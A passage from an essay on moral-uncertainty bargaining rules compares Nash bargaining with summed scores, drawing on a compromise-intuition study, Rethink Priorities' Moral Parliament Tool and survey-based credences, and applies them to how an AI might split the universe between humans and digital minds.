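Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to pick the best compromise between three groups of equal size. Participants chose among three proposals from a health department, which would bring each group benefits such as shorter waits, cheaper visits or extra years of life. In one example, one proposal saves one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

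In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, 54% of the 216 responses from people who saw only the numbers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. The rest went to the third proposal. Among people who also saw charts, 67% to 76% of responses matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum, depending on the chart. Responses matched the product far more often than the sum both with a chart that showed the sum as an area and with one that showed the product as a volume.

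People without charts may not have understood the task well. When both rules recommended the same proposal, they picked it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. People with charts picked it between 64% and 76% of the time.

More seriously, the main test may not have measured a preference for the product at all. It used only three benefit levels, 1, 51 and 101, so the rules can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives all three groups 51 and another gives 1 to one group and 101 to the other two. Someone who dislikes leaving a group with almost nothing would choose the first proposal without considering the product.

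Moore and colleagues have a partial answer. They found the same trend when they drew the benefits at random from the whole range between 1 and 101. They also compared the product with a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Whatever the size of the penalty, participants preferred the product's choice wherever the two rules disagreed. This is good evidence against simply adding benefits up, and weaker evidence for Nash's exact formula. (Moore and colleagues doubt that people do the multiplication in their heads.)

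The study provides much less evidence about the disagreement point. Moore and colleagues required every benefit to be at least 1 because the product works poorly below that. They call 1 the disagreement point in one place but say elsewhere that they measure gains from zero, though this makes no difference in the medical example. Participants judged finished proposals, and the scenario did not specify what would happen if the groups failed to agree.

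That could reverse the answer. Suppose that without a deal, the two luckier groups would save $50 each and the other group nothing. The equal proposal then gives gains of 51, 1 and 1, with a product of 51, while the unequal one gives gains of 1, 51 and 51, with a product of 2,601. So even if all of Moore and colleagues' findings are right, they don't determine whether humans should get 10% of the universe or none of it.

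The setting also differs from a moral parliament in ways that probably make compromise easier. All three groups count equally, so the study does not test whether a view with 10% credence should have a tenth of the bargaining power. The groups' benefits are measured in the same units, but moral theories may not share a common unit. The wording of the question, which called for the best "compromise", may also suggest equal treatment.

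Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where the rules agreed, it did better than guessing only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Its results improved with randomly drawn benefits, and smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. These models are all several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would choose.

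Adding up the scores and using the Nash formula often lead to the same choice. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules gave different results in 89 of 12,600 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom self-driving cars should save, and in about 1.5% of cases from a larger collection of everyday dilemmas. The division between humans and digital minds could easily be an exception, because adding up the scores can leave humans with nothing when the Nash formula gives them a share.

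### Parliaments for charity budgets

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is the closest thing to a working moral parliament. A user fills it with delegates for various worldviews, and the tool divides a budget between 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of numbers from 0 to 1 for the weight it gives to different species, future people, preventing harm, justice and so on. Each project has matching numbers for the kinds of good it does, plus a scale and a chance of success. The tool combines these into a score for every project on every worldview.

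The Kantian delegate, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and cares about justice but not pleasure. Rethink Priorities admits that such numerical weights may misrepresent deontologists, who may think in terms of permissible and impermissible acts instead of amounts of value. This is a significant weakness for judging humanity's prospects, because deontologists are among the delegates most likely to defend human lives.

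As a demonstration, Rethink Priorities built a parliament that roughly reflected the moral views of the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities changed the decision rule while keeping the delegates and projects the same.

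| Rule | How it works in the tool | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | The worldview with the most credence decides | Mostly catastrophe prevention |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Adds the scores, weighted by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Eliminates the project with the fewest first choices until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Picks the split that most delegates find at least 80% as good as their ideal | Several causes, but little for global health |
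| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from the marketplace split and looks for mutual gains | Almost the same as the marketplace |

A later test in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) showed an equally large effect. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, kept the credences and facts fixed and found that the choice of rule could send at least 75% of the money to any one of the three cause areas. Some rules are also sensitive to the list of projects. Adding one project on pest control substantially changed the result of a Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it beats, but barely changed the results of most other rules.

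In the last two rows of the table, treating credence as property and bargaining with Nash's formula give similar results, mostly because of where the bargaining starts. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, the tool's disagreement point is proportional ownership, and bargains from there are fairly rare. Suppose two worldviews have $100 each and different favourite projects. They gain by pooling their money on a third project only if each considers it more than half as good, dollar for dollar, as its own favourite. Few projects pass that test for worldviews as different as the ones in this parliament. Starting from random dictatorship, the same formula could give very different results, as it did for the human share.

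The tool also leaves out deals that delegates carry out over time. Rethink Priorities expects wagers on unknown facts to be among the most common deals in real moral bargaining, and Dai's trade across possible universes is one such wager.

None of the published results involve a choice between humans and digital minds. The tool accepts new worldviews and projects, so a user could add that choice, but the result would depend heavily on the numbers the user entered. Rethink Priorities' team spent many hours discussing the existing numbers and found it hard to reach a consensus, even though little was at stake.

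In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide real donations between charitable funds. The model can combine its worldviews by up to nine methods, including Nash bargaining. Rethink Priorities said that giving any meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years away gives catastrophe prevention a very large score. The recommended split draws on 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, so the worldviews that do value it can't determine the whole split. An AI could similarly hedge by using several bargaining rules, but it would then need to decide how much weight to give each one.

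### Surveys as a source of credences

The shares in the demonstration's parliament came from a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community. Rethink Priorities reports that about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which would give that view about 17% of the seats. If all these negative utilitarians held the strong form and the disagreement point were the worst-case point, the AI in the earlier model would leave about 17% of the universe empty.

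One good reason not to use such figures as credences is that the people who join this community are unusually sympathetic to utilitarianism. The PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers is less self-selected, and neither consequentialism nor deontology has a majority there. But even a perfect sample of experts would only show what experts believe, and many of them could share the same mistake.

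Asking people which view they identify with most also hides the doubts that a moral parliament is supposed to represent. If everyone had 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, they would all choose utilitarianism in the survey, and deontology would get no seats.

Davis argues that even sincere confidence is a poor guide to how much credence a theory deserves. He imagines a field with ten rival accounts of the origin of life, where experts have disagreed for decades about methods as well as conclusions and there is little hope of decisive evidence. Many of these experts claim to be at least 75% sure of their favourite account. Davis thinks an outsider should not put much more than 10% on any of the ten, and an expert not much more than 20%. Moral philosophy seems to him to be in a similar position. The comparison isn't perfect, because moral theories can overlap and their number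 depends on how finely one divides them, but it counts against giving the total view 90% credence merely because its supporters are sure of it.

Davis also warns about exaggerated versions of a theory. Suppose the AI has 10% credence in a contractualist theory and 0.1% in a version with the same recommendations but 100,000 times the stakes. If the AI adds up credence-weighted scores, the exaggerated version counts for 1,000 times as much as the ordinary one. Under the weighted Nash formula, the exaggerated version adds only its 0.1% to the exponent.

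For humans, a better argument about the disagreement point might matter more than better surveys. Suppose the credence in human-protecting views is between 3.5%, the deontologists' share in the survey, and a third, roughly the share of seats Rethink Priorities gave to all the worldviews furthest from standard utilitarianism. With the worst case as the disagreement point, the human share in the earlier model would be between 0.019% and 0.071%, whereas proportional ownership would give humans 3.5% even at the lowest credence.
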